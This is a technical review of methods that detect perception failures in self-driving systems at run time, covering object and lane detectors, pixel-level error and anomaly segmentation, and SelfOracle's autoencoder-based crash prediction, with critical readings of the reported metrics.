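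The pooled activations beat both baselines in every row, but the box count would have been a stronger baseline if frames with *few* boxes had been treated as suspicious. Reversing a score in this way turns an AUROC of a into 1 − a. On KITTI, the reversed count would have given 0.872 and 0.890, the second of which is higher than the trained failure detector's 0.846. On BDD it would have reached only about 0.63. At least on KITTI, then, the activations may predict failures largely by indicating that a frame has few detected objects. Per-frame mAP can change sharply in such frames, because missing the only object in a frame brings the score to zero, while missing one object in ten lowers it far less.

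Rahman and colleagues also tried features from a network trained to classify everyday photographs and unconnected to the object detector. These reached 0.851 and 0.831 on KITTI, and 0.744 and 0.734 on BDD. Much of the signal is therefore available from the image alone. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* later tested directly whether internal activations add anything to what is visible outside the model.

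### A distant car and a pedestrian ahead

If an object detector draws every box accurately, produces no false boxes, and misses one object, its average precision for each class is the share of that class's objects it found. The table shows these values for two invented street scenes. In both, one of the cars is parked 80 metres away and one of the pedestrians is stepping into the self-driving car's path.

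| Scene | Missed object | Average precision, cars | Average precision, pedestrians | Per-frame mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cars, 2 pedestrians | Distant car | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 cars, 2 pedestrians | Pedestrian ahead | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 2 cars, 10 pedestrians | Distant car | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 cars, 10 pedestrians | Pedestrian ahead | 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 |

In the first scene the two misses get the same score, although only one of them could be fatal. In the second scene the missed parked car gets a worse score than the missed pedestrian, so with a threshold of 0.8 only the missed car makes the frame a failure. With a threshold of 0.5, which Rahman and colleagues use for their example images, none of the four frames is a failure. Even a failure detector that learned this label perfectly would not flag the frame in which the car is driving towards a pedestrian it has missed.

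In real frames, false and badly placed boxes also lower the score. Rahman and colleagues consider this breadth an advantage over methods that catch only one kind of error. According to the 2026 audit, however, a per-frame score of this type combines missed objects, false boxes, the ranking of confidence scores and the accuracy of positions, so a low value doesn't show which of them went wrong. This objection seems stronger for a moving car, which should brake if the detector missed a pedestrian but keep going if it reported one that isn't there.

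*Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) starts from a list of what has failed, generates a range of scenes that might be the real one given those failures, and estimates the risk to the car's task. It assumes that another component has already detected and identified the failure, so it can't replace a detector of missed objects.

### Counting any missed object

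Under a simpler label, a frame is a failure if the object detector misses at least one object in it. *LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) adopts this label from earlier work by Yatbaz's group because averaging over classes can hide a single miss. All four frames in the table above would be failures. A missed distant car still counts as much as a missed pedestrian, but averaging can no longer hide the missed pedestrian.

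Yatbaz's group developed several failure detectors for driving that use the activations of the object detector's backbone. In *Run-time Introspection of 2D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems* (2024), Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues trained a classifier directly on the last backbone layer's activations, without hand-designed summary features. In a 2023 paper, *Introspection of 2D Object Detection Using Processed Neural Activation Patterns*, they had argued that raw activations can be misleading. Processing the activations first reduced the share of missed errors by 14% on BDD and improved overall error detection by 3%.

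Keser and Knoll re-ran these two approaches using the missed-object label on KITTI and BDD100K, the full version of BDD. They compared both with a classifier trained on the object detector's confidence scores and with their own method, which learns how much weight to give each of four backbone layers. The table gives AUROC for the object detectors DETR and Faster R-CNN.

| Dataset | Object detector | Confidence scores | Last layer, raw | Last layer, processed | Four layers |
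|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | DETR | 0.854 | 0.891 | 0.887 | 0.912 |
| KITTI | Faster R-CNN | 0.735 | 0.793 | 0.772 | 0.842 |
| BDD100K | DETR | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.770 | 0.805 |
| BDD100K | Faster R-CNN | 0.701 | 0.697 | 0.699 | 0.716 |

The benefit of processing the activations did not reappear. Raw activations did slightly better in three of the four rows, and processing never reduced the share of failures missed. On BDD100K with DETR, for instance, the failure detector missed 33% of failures with raw activations and 39% with processed ones. The original study may have used a different label or object detector, so this isn't a strict replication, but it suggests that the benefit depends on the set-up.

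Confidence also looks much better here than in the earlier comparisons. On BDD100K, the confidence scores beat the last layer with both object detectors and came within 0.015 of the best method, possibly because Keser and Knoll trained a classifier on the scores, while Rahman and colleagues and the lidar study set in advance which scores would count as suspicious. The scores of detected objects can't describe a missed one, but fog or a dense crowd affects the detected objects too, and a trained classifier can learn that pattern. Any claim that activations beat confidence should therefore rest on a comparison with a classifier trained on the confidence scores.

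The four-layer method has the highest AUROC throughout, but at its chosen threshold it missed 21% of DETR's failures on KITTI, while the last-layer methods missed 6%. Keser and Knoll attribute this to the small number of failures in that test. They also show two false alarms on frames where the object detector had found vehicles or a bicycle that the human annotators had left out, and suggest that the alarms indicate missing annotations. That seems generous, because the object detector had found those objects, so an alarm for a miss was still wrong.

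### Lidar, and several frames at once

With lidar, early layers seem to be the most useful. In *Run-Time Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems* (2024), Yatbaz's group tested two object detectors, PointPillars and CenterPoint, on the driving datasets KITTI and nuScenes. Early layers improved error detection but took more computation. The group attributes the improvement to these layers keeping more spatial detail, which suits the sparse points a lidar returns. The same pattern doesn't hold for cameras, where Keser and Knoll's method gave almost no weight to the first layer.

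TRIM, from October 2026, also uses information from earlier frames. Yatbaz and colleagues reduce each channel of two early and middle layers of CenterPoint to five numbers: the mean, standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles. This gives 1,920 numbers per frame. A small network then processes these numbers for four successive frames, which span 1.5 seconds.

Their failure label covers only road users up to 50 metres ahead and within 5.5 metres to either side. A road user counts as missed if the detector places no box of the right class within 3 metres of it. The area limits exclude many harmless misses, such as a car parked in a side street, but a missed truck 50 metres away still counts as much as a missed cyclist at 5 metres. About 15% of the 6,019 test frames from nuScenes were failures.

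The four-frame version reached an AUROC of 0.704, compared with 0.686 for the one-frame version. A novelty score based on the distance to the 50 most similar failure-free training frames reached 0.617. The gain from using four frames is small, and the error margins that Yatbaz and colleagues give include only the variation between training runs, not the variation from the choice of 150 test scenes.

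To catch 95% of failures, TRIM has to raise an alarm on 76% of the failure-free frames. About 18% of its alarms would then be right, compared with 15% of random alarms. To catch 50% of failures, it has to raise an alarm on 24% of the failure-free frames, and about 27% of its alarms would be right. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore offer TRIM as one of several low-compute signals, not as an alarm on its own.

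They also trained versions to predict future misses. One that used three layers scored 0.697 for half a second ahead and 0.668 for 2.5 seconds ahead. They point out that part of this performance may come from misses that last. If the object detector overlooks a van now, it will probably still overlook it in half a second, so the failure detector could score well by recognising the present miss. These scores therefore don't measure how far in advance it can warn of a miss.

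### New places and conditions

A failure detector matters most when the car is somewhere unlike its training data. How well Rahman and colleagues' failure detector transferred between datasets depended heavily on which one it was trained on. It did as well on BDD after training on KITTI as after training on BDD itself. When it was trained on BDD and run on KITTI, its AUROC dropped to 0.696 with the smaller backbone and 0.587 with the larger.

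They don't explain the difference. One possibility is that BDD includes many night and bad-weather scenes, on which an object detector trained on KITTI's daytime images often fails. Telling day from night would then be enough to predict many of the failures. In that test with the smaller backbone, features from a network trained only to recognise types of place reached 0.837, nearly as high as the activations, which fits this idea. But their score of only 0.637 with the larger backbone does not fit it.

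Rahman and colleagues present the cross-dataset results more favourably because recall rose. With the larger backbone, the failure detector trained on BDD and tested on KITTI caught 81.4% of failures, while those tested on the dataset they were trained on caught between 52% and 66%. But they give no false-alarm rate. With an AUROC of 0.587, a recall of 81.4% implies a false-alarm rate of at least 28%, or at least 64% if the ROC curve flattens steadily, as such curves usually do. Average precision was also high, at 0.822, but even the box count scored 0.736 with an AUROC below chance. Probably around three quarters of the frames were failures, in which case even a poor failure detector's alarms would mostly be correct.

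Estimates of a detector's accuracy are steadier when averaged over more frames. In *Online Monitoring of Object Detection Performance During Deployment* (2020), Rahman's group switched from single frames to a sliding window of images, because per-frame accuracy fluctuates and can cause needless alarms. *LanePerf* (Wu, Slieter and colleagues, 2025) estimates a lane detector's F1 score over segments of about 200 frames. Its network combines features of the whole image, from a large pretrained model (CLIP), with the lane detector's features for each lane it found.

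Wu and colleagues trained their estimator of lane-detector performance on labelled segments from familiar conditions, then tested it on ten changes of scene, weather or time of day, such as from residential streets to car parks or from day to night. Its estimates were off by 0.117 on average, and their rank correlation with the true scores was 0.727. Averaging the lane detector's confidence, without any training, gave an average error of 0.130 and a correlation of 0.669, but was more accurate than the trained estimator on motorways and at night. Two baselines that corrected the confidence using data from familiar conditions had larger errors than the uncorrected average, at 0.176 and 0.183, which Wu and colleagues attribute to overfitting to those conditions.

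Lane detectors can also miss everything in a frame. When a network finds no lanes, there may be none or it may have missed them all, and there are no detections from which to compute an average confidence. LanePerf, by Wu and colleagues, substitutes a learned placeholder for the missing detections and uses the image features to judge which case applies. In their example, a car is in the middle of a turn, and neither the network nor the human labels showed any lanes. The confidence baseline estimated an F1 of zero, while LanePerf's estimate was closer to the true value.

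LanePerf suits its intended uses, such as judging whether a lane detector is ready for a new region and choosing which recordings to label. It is less suited to warning of failures during driving, because a segment lasts about 20 seconds at ten frames a second, and a lane that disappears for one of those seconds barely changes the score.

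## Finding wrongly labelled pixels in street scenes

A semantic segmentation network gives every pixel in an image a class, such as road, car or person. For each pixel it outputs a probability for every class, and the most probable class becomes the label. A failure detector can therefore mark the parts of the image where the label is probably wrong.

A network can mislabel a pixel for two reasons. It may confuse two of the classes it was trained on, for example by labelling the edge of a pavement as road. Or the object may belong to none of those classes, like a lost tyre, so every available label is wrong. Researchers usually call the search for ordinary mistakes error detection or failure detection, and the search for unknown objects anomaly segmentation. They often try the same methods on both, but a method that does well on one can do badly on the other.

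### Learning the probability of the true class

The simplest failure detector uses the network's confidence, which is the highest of its class probabilities. In *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) point out that this confidence tends to be high even when the label is wrong, because it is by definition the largest probability. They prefer the probability the network gave to the true class.

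Suppose a network chooses between road, pavement and grass, and outputs probabilities of 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05 for a pixel that is really pavement. It labels the pixel as road with a confidence of 0.55, which is 0.15 higher than the probability of the true class. The gap is much wider for a confident mistake. With outputs of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, it would be 0.97.

For a network with K classes, the probability of the true class comes with two guarantees:

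- Above 1/2, the label is right. The probabilities add up to one, so no other class can also reach 1/2.
- Below 1/K, the label is wrong. The highest of K probabilities is always at least 1/K, so it must belong to another class.

When the probability of the true class lies between these limits, the label can be right or wrong. For the pavement pixel this probability is 0.40, which is between 1/3 and 1/2, and the label is wrong. If the outputs had been 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 and the first class had been true, the probability of the true class would also have been 0.40, but the label would have been right. With 19 classes, the range runs from about 0.05 to 0.5. Corbière and colleagues found that the true-class probabilities of right and wrong predictions overlapped very little in practice, possibly because modern networks are overconfident and rarely spread their probabilities evenly.

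Nobody knows the true class of a pixel while the car is driving, so they trained a second network, ConfidNet, to estimate its probability. ConfidNet minimises the squared error over N training pixels:

loss = [(ĉ₁ − c₁)² + (ĉ₂ − c₂)² + … + (ĉ_N − c_N)²] / N

Here c is the probability that the main network gave to the true class, and ĉ is ConfidNet's estimate of it. If ConfidNet outputs 0.50 for the pavement pixel, that pixel adds (0.50 − 0.40)² = 0.01 to the sum. The two guarantees apply to c, not ĉ, so a pixel with an estimate of 0.6 can still have the wrong label.

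ConfidNet takes the features that the main network computes just before its output and passes them through five more layers. The main network's weights stay fixed, so its labels don't change. In a second phase of training, Corbière and colleagues also adjust ConfidNet's own copy of the layers that produce those features.

On CamVid, a small dataset of road scenes, ConfidNet detected errors with an average precision of 0.505, compared with 0.485 for the network's confidence and 0.494 for Monte Carlo dropout. The AUROCs were even closer, at 0.850, 0.844 and 0.846. A version trained to predict only whether each label was right or wrong had an average precision of 0.490, barely better than the network's confidence. Corbière and colleagues suspect that training on the probability of the true class gives the detector more detailed information, which matters most when it has few errors to learn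 from.

### Creating errors to learn from

ConfidNet learned from the main network's training images, on which a well-trained network makes few mistakes. The 2018 predictor of steering errors used separate data for this reason. Corbière and colleagues tried holding out 10% of the data for ConfidNet, but this lowered its average precision for five of the six combinations of dataset and network. Average precision barely changed on CamVid (from 0.503 to 0.502), but it fell from 0.573 to 0.334 for one of the two networks that read handwritten digits. The main network was so accurate on digits that the small held-out set contained no more errors than the full training set.

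In *Synthesize then Compare*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2020) instead use cross-validation. They train four segmentation networks, each on three quarters of the training images, and record each network's errors on the remaining quarter.

The shortage gets worse as segmentation improves. In *Triggering Failures*, Besnier, Bursuc and colleagues (2021) tested ConfidNet on BDD Anomaly, a set of real street scenes that keeps all images with motorcycles or trains out of the training data, so that these objects are unknown to the network. With SegNet, an older segmentation network, ConfidNet reached an AUROC of 0.819, against 0.801 for the network's own confidence. With the newer DeepLab v3+, ConfidNet reached 0.809, slightly below the 0.814 for the network's confidence.

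Besnier and colleagues solve the shortage by creating errors. Their detector, ObsNet, learns from images that they have altered to make the segmentation network fail:

1. They take a training image x with correct labels y and choose a random shape somewhere in it.
2. For every pixel value inside the shape, they calculate whether raising or lowering it would increase the segmentation network's loss.
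3. They shift each of those values by a small amount ε in the harmful direction.
4. They run the segmentation network on the altered image and record which pixels it now labels wrongly.
5. They train ObsNet to predict, for each pixel, the probability that the label is wrong.

The altered image is

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(Seg(x), y)) · Ω(x)

where L is the loss, ∇ₓL is its gradient with respect to the image, and Ω(x) is 1 inside the shape and 0 outside it. On CamVid, ε was 0.02. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a value of 0.50 inside the shape becomes 0.48 or 0.52, too small a change for a person to notice. Machine-learning researchers call this an adversarial attack. ObsNet needs it only for training, so it doesn't slow the detector down in the car.

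Attacking random shapes during training helped ObsNet more than attacking every pixel. On CamVid images into which Besnier and colleagues had pasted animals, its AUROC was 0.891 without attacks, about 0.896 with attacks on every pixel and 0.909 with attacks on random shapes. They think a local patch imitates an unknown object better than a change to the whole image does. Training the segmentation network itself on the attacked images made it less accurate. Its mean intersection over union (IoU), which measures how closely the predicted and true areas of each class overlap, dropped from 49.6% to 41.6%.

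ObsNet has the same design as the segmentation network, starts from its weights, and receives both the image and the segmentation network's internal features. In a test without attacks, removing the internal features reduced its AUROC from 0.891 to 0.744, while removing the image reduced it only to 0.882.

The table shows AUROC on CamVid, first for ordinary errors and then with the pasted animals.

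| Detector | Ordinary errors | With pasted animals |
|---|---|---|
| Network's confidence | 0.844 | 0.832 |
| ConfidNet | 0.886 | 0.851 |
| Ensemble of three networks | 0.881 | 0.877 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 50 passes | 0.885 | 0.901 |
| ObsNet with attacks | 0.903 | 0.909 |

The second column mixes the two kinds of error, because Besnier and colleagues use measures that cover both misclassified pixels and unknown objects. Even so, the two columns show that ConfidNet matches Monte Carlo dropout on ordinary errors but falls well behind it once the animals appear, as one would expect of a detector trained only on ordinary errors.

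ObsNet leads in both columns, but it is only slightly ahead of the uncertainty methods on BDD Anomaly, where the unknown objects are real, scoring 0.828 against 0.826 for dropout and 0.823 for the ensemble. This may be because a cut-out animal pasted at a random position looks more like ObsNet's artificial patches than a real motorcycle does. The ensemble also had fewer networks than the five that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend. Speed is the stronger argument for ObsNet. It ran 21 times faster than dropout with 50 passes, although it roughly doubles the computation and memory that segmentation needs.

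### Redrawing the scene from the predicted classes

A plain autoencoder rebuilds the camera image without using the main network's output, so the reconstruction error is the same whether the main network labels a tyre on the road correctly or as road. The error can show only that the input is unusual. It may not show even that, because Lis, Nakka and colleagues observed in *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis* (2019) that autoencoders tend to produce a lower-quality copy of any image, including any unknown objects in it.

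Lis and colleagues instead rebuild the image from the predicted class map, using a generator, a network trained to turn class maps into realistic street photographs. Where the segmentation network has labelled the tyre as road, the generator paints empty road, and the difference from the camera image reveals the mistake. The comparison tests the prediction because the rebuilt image depends on the predicted labels. In one of their examples, the detector flagged some people in a scene whom one segmentation network had mislabelled, but flagged nothing when a second network labelled the people correctly.

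A class map records neither colour nor texture, so a red car may be redrawn in blue even when its label is correct. Subtracting one image from the other would therefore not work. Lis and colleagues instead trained a "discrepancy network" to tell important differences from harmless ones, using the camera image, the redrawn image and the class map. To create training examples without using unknown objects, they took correct class maps and changed the labels of randomly chosen objects to other known classes. They then redrew the scenes from the altered maps and trained the network to mark the objects whose labels they had changed.

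They tested the method on Lost and Found, a dataset of small items such as cargo and toys on the street, and on 60 images they had collected of animals, rocks and other objects on or near roads. It beat Monte Carlo dropout, an ensemble of four networks, and an autoencoder trained on patches of road. *Pixel-wise Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes* (2021) gives its AUROC as 0.82 on Lost and Found and 0.83 on the 60 images. On the road area of Lost and Found alone, the AUROC was 0.93. The road-patch autoencoder also improved considerably under this restriction, but did badly on the 60 images, where the road surfaces looked different from those in its training data.

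Some apparent false alarms were reasonable, such as a rubbish bin that the annotators had not marked as an obstacle. Others came from unusual versions of known things, including a fence and a dark sky. Lis and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining false alarms would be a distraction in a real car. The method also misses unknown objects that resemble a known class. In one image, the segmentation network labelled an animal as a person, and the discrepancy network did not flag the error. A car relying on that label would still have detected something in its way.

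Xia and colleagues extended the approach to ordinary errors. Their detector, SynthCP, also redraws the scene from the class map. A comparison network, trained on errors collected by cross-validation, then estimates which pixels have the wrong label. Their control was a "direct" predictor with the same design and training but no redrawn image. The table shows their results on Cityscapes, a larger dataset of street scenes, for two segmentation networks, FCN-8 and DeepLab-v2.

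| Detector | Average precision, FCN-8 | Average precision, DeepLab-v2 | AUROC, FCN-8 | AUROC, DeepLab-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's confidence | 0.503 | 0.485 | 0.915 | 0.923 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.492 | 0.479 | 0.915 | 0.922 |
| Estimated true-class probability | 0.485 | 0.456 | 0.903 | 0.891 |
| Direct predictor | 0.522 | 0.488 | 0.926 | 0.929 |
| SynthCP | 0.555 | 0.500 | 0.929 | 0.930 |

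The redrawn image added 0.034 to average precision for FCN-8 and 0.012 for DeepLab-v2, but almost nothing to AUROC. Generating an image for every frame is a lot of extra computation for such a small gain. The detector did transfer well, though. After training on DeepLab-v2's errors, it detected FCN-8's errors with an average precision of 0.531, higher than that of the direct predictor trained for FCN-8.

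On CamVid, estimating the true-class probability, as ConfidNet does, had worked slightly better than using the network's own confidence, but it did worse on this larger dataset. Xia and colleagues suggest that this probability is hard to learn for every pixel of a large image.

### False alarms from a poor drawing

The comparison relies on the generator producing a faithful image from a correct class map. If the generator draws a correctly labelled fence badly, the redrawn fence differs from the real one and the detector raises a false alarm. Xia and colleagues say this is probably why SynthCP produced slightly more false alarms than the direct predictor on Cityscapes.

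The problem was much larger when they searched for unknown objects in StreetHazards, a set of simulated street scenes with 250 kinds of unknown object. For this task SynthCP has no trained comparison network to filter out harmless differences. It passes the real and the redrawn image through the segmentation network and compares the features at each pixel:

score = 1 − cosine similarity of the two feature vectors

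To catch 95% of the pixels in unknown objects, this score had to flag 46% of the other pixels. Its AUROC was 0.819, compared with 0.877 for the network's confidence, which needs no redrawing.

Xia and colleagues fixed this by replacing the score with one minus the segmentation network's confidence wherever that confidence exceeded 0.999, which makes the score almost zero at those pixels. The false-alarm rate dropped to 28.4% and the AUROC rose to 0.885. Average precision was 9.3%, compared with 6.6% for confidence alone. However, the fix brings back the weakness that redrawing was meant to avoid. If the network labels a tyre as road with a confidence above 0.999, SynthCP no longer uses the difference between the two images.

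Better generators should help, since *Pixel-wise Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes* notes that these methods depend heavily on the quality of both the segmentation and the redrawn image. Its reimplementation of the 2019 method also outperformed the original. *FSNet* (2021) instead trains the segmentation network and the failure detector together. It therefore lacks an advantage of ConfidNet, ObsNet and SynthCP, which can all be added to an existing network without changing its labels.

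### Judging whole regions by their uncertainty

Planning depends on whether there is a pedestrian ahead, and a few doubtful pixels around the pedestrian's outline matter little. In *Prediction Error Meta Classification in Semantic Segmentation*, Rottmann, Colling and colleagues (2018) therefore judge whole regions, each a connected patch of pixels with the same predicted class. They call this meta-classification because a second classifier decides whether the first one's output is true or false.

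They start with two measures of how widely the network spreads its probabilities at a pixel. For q classes with probabilities f₁, f₂, …, f_q, in descending order, these are

entropy: E = −(f₁ log f₁ + f₂ log f₂ + … + f_q log f_q) / log q

probability margin: D = 1 − f₁ + f₂

E and D are both 0 when one class has all the probability and 1 when every class has the same probability. For the pavement pixel, with outputs of 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05, E is about 0.77 and D is 0.85. Neither requires the true class, so a car can calculate them as it drives.

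Rottmann and colleagues average these measures over each region, with separate averages for its interior and its boundary. The separation matters because the probabilities are usually spread out wherever two classes meet, even when both labels are right. The averages, the region's size and the ratio of its area to its boundary make 15 numbers in total. A logistic regression, a simple trainable classifier, uses these numbers and the region's average class probabilities to predict whether the region overlaps at all with a real region of the same class.

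On the 500 validation images of Cityscapes, a strong segmentation network produced 45,194 regions, of which 11,331 did not overlap any real region of the same class. Meta-classification identified these false regions with an AUROC of 0.877, compared with 0.779 for average entropy alone. For a weaker segmentation network, the figures were 0.868 and 0.767. The same 15 numbers also predicted how well a region matched the real one, explaining 75% of the variation in overlap for the strong network, compared with 49% for entropy.

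At the threshold Rottmann and colleagues used, the meta-classifier found about 60% of the strong network's false regions. Its overall accuracy of 81.9% implies that it also rejected about 11% of the regions that matched something. Every region counts equally in these figures, whatever its size or distance from the car. These figures can't be compared with the Cityscapes results for SynthCP, which are measured per pixel.

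The method starts from the main network's uncertainty, but it needs labelled errors to combine the measures. The classifier that Keser and Knoll trained on an object detector's confidence scores also needed them.

Working with regions also brings back the problem of missed objects. If the network labels a pedestrian as road, those pixels become part of the large road region, which overlaps almost perfectly with the real road, so the meta-classifier has no false "person" region to reject. To address this, *MetaFusion* (2019) first adjusts the class probabilities to favour rare classes, which produces more regions for them. It then uses meta-classification to decide which of the additional regions to discard.

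### Unknown objects in recent benchmarks

Results for unknown objects depend heavily on what counts as a failure. On StreetHazards, Xia and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.699 for Monte Carlo dropout, while Besnier and colleagues measured 0.922. They used different segmentation networks, which may explain part of the difference. But Xia and colleagues also counted only the pixels of unknown objects as failures, while Besnier and colleagues included ordinary mistakes. Average precision differed even more, at 7.5% and 98.8%. Besnier and colleagues appear to calculate it for finding correct pixels, which make up most of every image, so even a poor detector scores above 90%.

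Shared benchmarks reduce this kind of confusion. Fishyscapes inserts foreign objects into Cityscapes images and also has a part based on Lost and Found. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* has one track for objects of any class absent from training and another for any obstacle on the road, whether or not its class is known. The obstacle track is closer to what a car needs, since familiar objects can block the road too. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) bases its review of the field on this track and a version of Lost and Found.

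*SegmentMeIfYouCan* also scores whole objects, because large objects count for more in pixel scores. Suppose an image contains a cow that covers 20,000 pixels and a brick that covers 200. A detector that finds the whole cow and misses the brick has a recall of 99% by pixels but only 50% by objects.

By 2026, simple confidence-based scores were far behind on these benchmarks. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports object-level F1 scores below 15% on the anomaly track and below 12% on the obstacle track for both the network's confidence and a novelty score based on distances between features. Mask2Anomaly, an earlier method that predicts whole regions instead of separate pixels, reached 69.8% on the obstacle track. A newer method built on Mask2Anomaly also uses a model trained on images and text, and it raised average precision on the anomaly track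 by 6.4 percentage points.

*Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (July 2026) reports an average precision of 92.8% on the anomaly track, with 2.9% of normal pixels flagged when the detector catches 95% of the anomalous ones. That is about the same as Maskomaly, an existing method that needs no extra training, so the newer method gained little on large, conspicuous objects. It gained more clearly on small hazards, where its average precision on the obstacle track was 4.7 points higher than Maskomaly's. On the Lost and Found part of Fishyscapes, it reached 75.0%, the best of the methods compared, helped by prompts for out-of-distribution objects.

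A Cityscapes image has about 2.1 million pixels, so even at a false-alarm rate of 2.9%, the detector would wrongly flag about 60,000 of them in every frame, enough to fill a square 246 pixels wide. Scattered pixels would be easy to ignore, but a solid patch in the car's lane could make it brake. A developer would have to decide how large a flagged patch must be, and how many frames it must last, before the car responds. The pixel scores don't show how often such a rule would raise a false alarm.

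## Reconstruction error as a warning: SelfOracle in a driving simulator

Most of the detectors described so far learned from labelled mistakes. An autoencoder needs only images of ordinary driving, and its reconstruction error can serve as the warning. Richter and Roy (2017), in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, tried this on a robot that navigated by camera. When the autoencoder reconstructed an image badly, the robot switched from its neural network to a slower, safer way of driving. In familiar kinds of surroundings, it drove 50% faster than it did with the safe method alone. Richter and Roy doubted that ensembles or dropout would give accurate uncertainty estimates for images very different from the training data.

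*Novelty Detection via Network Saliency in Visual-based Deep Learning* (Chen, Yoon and Shao, 2019) describes the set-up as a model race car in a hallway. The car treated an image as novel if its error was higher than that of 99% of the training images. Richter's doctoral thesis, *Autonomous navigation in unknown environments using machine learning* (2017), adds a way for the robot to label its own experience, so it could start with no training and gradually learn new types of surroundings.

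A novelty detector suits this robot because the robot has a safe fallback, so a false alarm only slows it down. False alarms matter more for a car in traffic, which often can't respond with so little disruption. Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019) applied novelty detection to simulated cars in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*. Their detector, SelfOracle, tries to predict crashes and departures from the road several seconds ahead.

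### How an autoencoder scores an image

An autoencoder has two halves. The encoder turns an image x, made up of D pixel values, into a much shorter list of numbers called the code. The decoder turns the code back into an image x′ of the original size. Training adjusts both halves to make x′ as close to x as possible. SelfOracle measures the difference as the mean squared error over all pixel values:

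error = [(x₁ − x′₁)² + (x₂ − x′₂)² + … + (x_D − x′_D)²] / D

The short code forces the network to learn what its training images have in common. If the network could copy its input, it would reproduce every image exactly, and the error could not be used to find unfamiliar ones. *An Introduction to Autoencoders* (2022) gives an example in which an autoencoder trained on 60,000 handwritten digits receives a picture of a shoe among pictures of digits. The shoe has the highest reconstruction error, at 0.062.

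Stocco and colleagues compared four autoencoders that process one image at a time. The simple one has a single hidden layer, the deep one has five fully connected layers, and the convolutional one uses layers that preserve the spatial layout of the image. The fourth, a variational autoencoder, encodes each image as a probability distribution over codes, and its usual training also keeps the codes of similar images close together. They also tested an LSTM that predicts the current image from the preceding ones, so its error measures how surprising the new image is.

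### Setting the threshold with a gamma distribution

The detector has no examples of failures from which to choose a threshold. SelfOracle's developers therefore choose the false-alarm rate ε they will tolerate in normal driving and derive the threshold from the errors on normal images. They fit a gamma distribution to these errors, a curve for positive quantities with a long tail to the right:

f(e) = β^α · e^(α−1) · exp(−βe) / Γ(α)

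Here e is the reconstruction error, α is the shape, β is the rate, and Γ is the gamma function, which makes the total probability equal one. The mean of the distribution is α/β. A standard statistical method, maximum likelihood, finds the values of α and β that make the observed errors most probable. The threshold θ is the error that a fraction ε of the distribution exceeds:

θ = F⁻¹(1 − ε)

where F(e) is the probability of an error no larger than e. In the example that Stocco and colleagues give for the variational autoencoder, the shape is 15 and the rate is 392, so the mean error is 15/392, or about 0.038. With ε = 0.01 the threshold is about 0.065, and with ε = 0.05 it is about 0.056. An image therefore has to be about 1.7 times as hard to rebuild as the average normal image to pass the stricter threshold.

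SelfOracle's developers justify the gamma curve by assuming that each pixel's error is normally distributed around zero, which makes the sum of the squared errors approximately gamma-distributed. But a shape parameter of 15 corresponds to about 30 independent pixel values of equal variance, and a camera image has tens of thousands. The errors of different pixels evidently rise and fall together, because some scenes are harder to reconstruct than others. The gamma curve fits the developers' histogram well, but it is better treated as a convenient approximation than as a result derived from the pixel errors.

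A single odd frame can have a high error without affecting the drive, so SelfOracle compares the average error of the last k frames with the threshold. Suppose k is 5 and the errors are 0.04, 0.04, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.04. The third frame alone would trigger an alarm at either threshold, but the average, 0.05, would not. Averaging also delays the alarm slightly when the scene really does change.

### Crashes in rain, snow, fog and darkness

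Stocco and colleagues tested SelfOracle in a simulator from Udacity, an online education company, with three tracks called Lake, Jungle and Mountain. For training data, they recorded ten laps on each track at up to 30 mph. The main models were DAVE-2, Epoch and Chauffeur, three existing networks that compute a steering angle from camera images. Chauffeur uses the previous 100 images.

Each driving model drove two laps of each track under eight conditions, for a total of 72 simulations. One condition matched the sunny training data. Four added rain, snow, fog or a day-night cycle, and three combined that cycle with one kind of weather. The light and weather rose and fell in intensity over 60 seconds, with rain ranging from 100 to 10,000 particles per second. Whenever the car crashed or left the road, the simulator put it back in a safe position.

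The failure label requires an early warning. Suppose the car crashes at frame 1,000:

- Frames 950 to 999 are the time a driver or a safety system would need to react. Alarms here don't count.
- Frames 920 to 949 form the failure window, about three seconds long. The detector has to raise its alarm here.
- Earlier blocks of 30 frames are failure-free windows, where an alarm is false.
- Frames 1,001 to 1,060 are left out, to give the car time to recover.

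At 10 to 12 frames a second, a correct alarm therefore comes roughly four to eight seconds before the crash. An alarm that first sounds two seconds before the crash counts as a miss. This rule is much stricter than the label used by Hecker and colleagues, under which an alarm at the moment of the failure is correct. The rule also excludes crashes that closely follow another crash, which is probably why the test set has 526 failure windows although the published dataset contains 765 crashes and departures from the road.

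### How often the alarm sounds

With ε = 0.05, the variational autoencoder caught 405 of the 526 failures, a recall of 77.0%. Its false-alarm rate was 4.6% in normal driving and 11.9% under the altered conditions. Its precision was 28.3%, or about 2.5 false alarms for every correct one. With ε = 0.01, recall fell to 55.9%, and the false-alarm rates fell to 0.2% in normal driving and 5.2% under the altered conditions.

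An hour contains 1,200 three-second windows, so a false-alarm rate of 4.6% means about 55 false alarms an hour in sunshine on a familiar track, or roughly one every 65 seconds. Drivers would not put up with that many. A rate of 0.2% would mean two or three an hour, but at that setting the detector misses nearly half of the crashes.

The introduction to the SelfOracle paper reports a recall of 77% with a false-alarm rate of 1% in normal driving, but the results table shows a false-alarm rate of 4.6% at that recall. At the stricter setting, the false-alarm rate is below 1%, but recall is only 55.9%.

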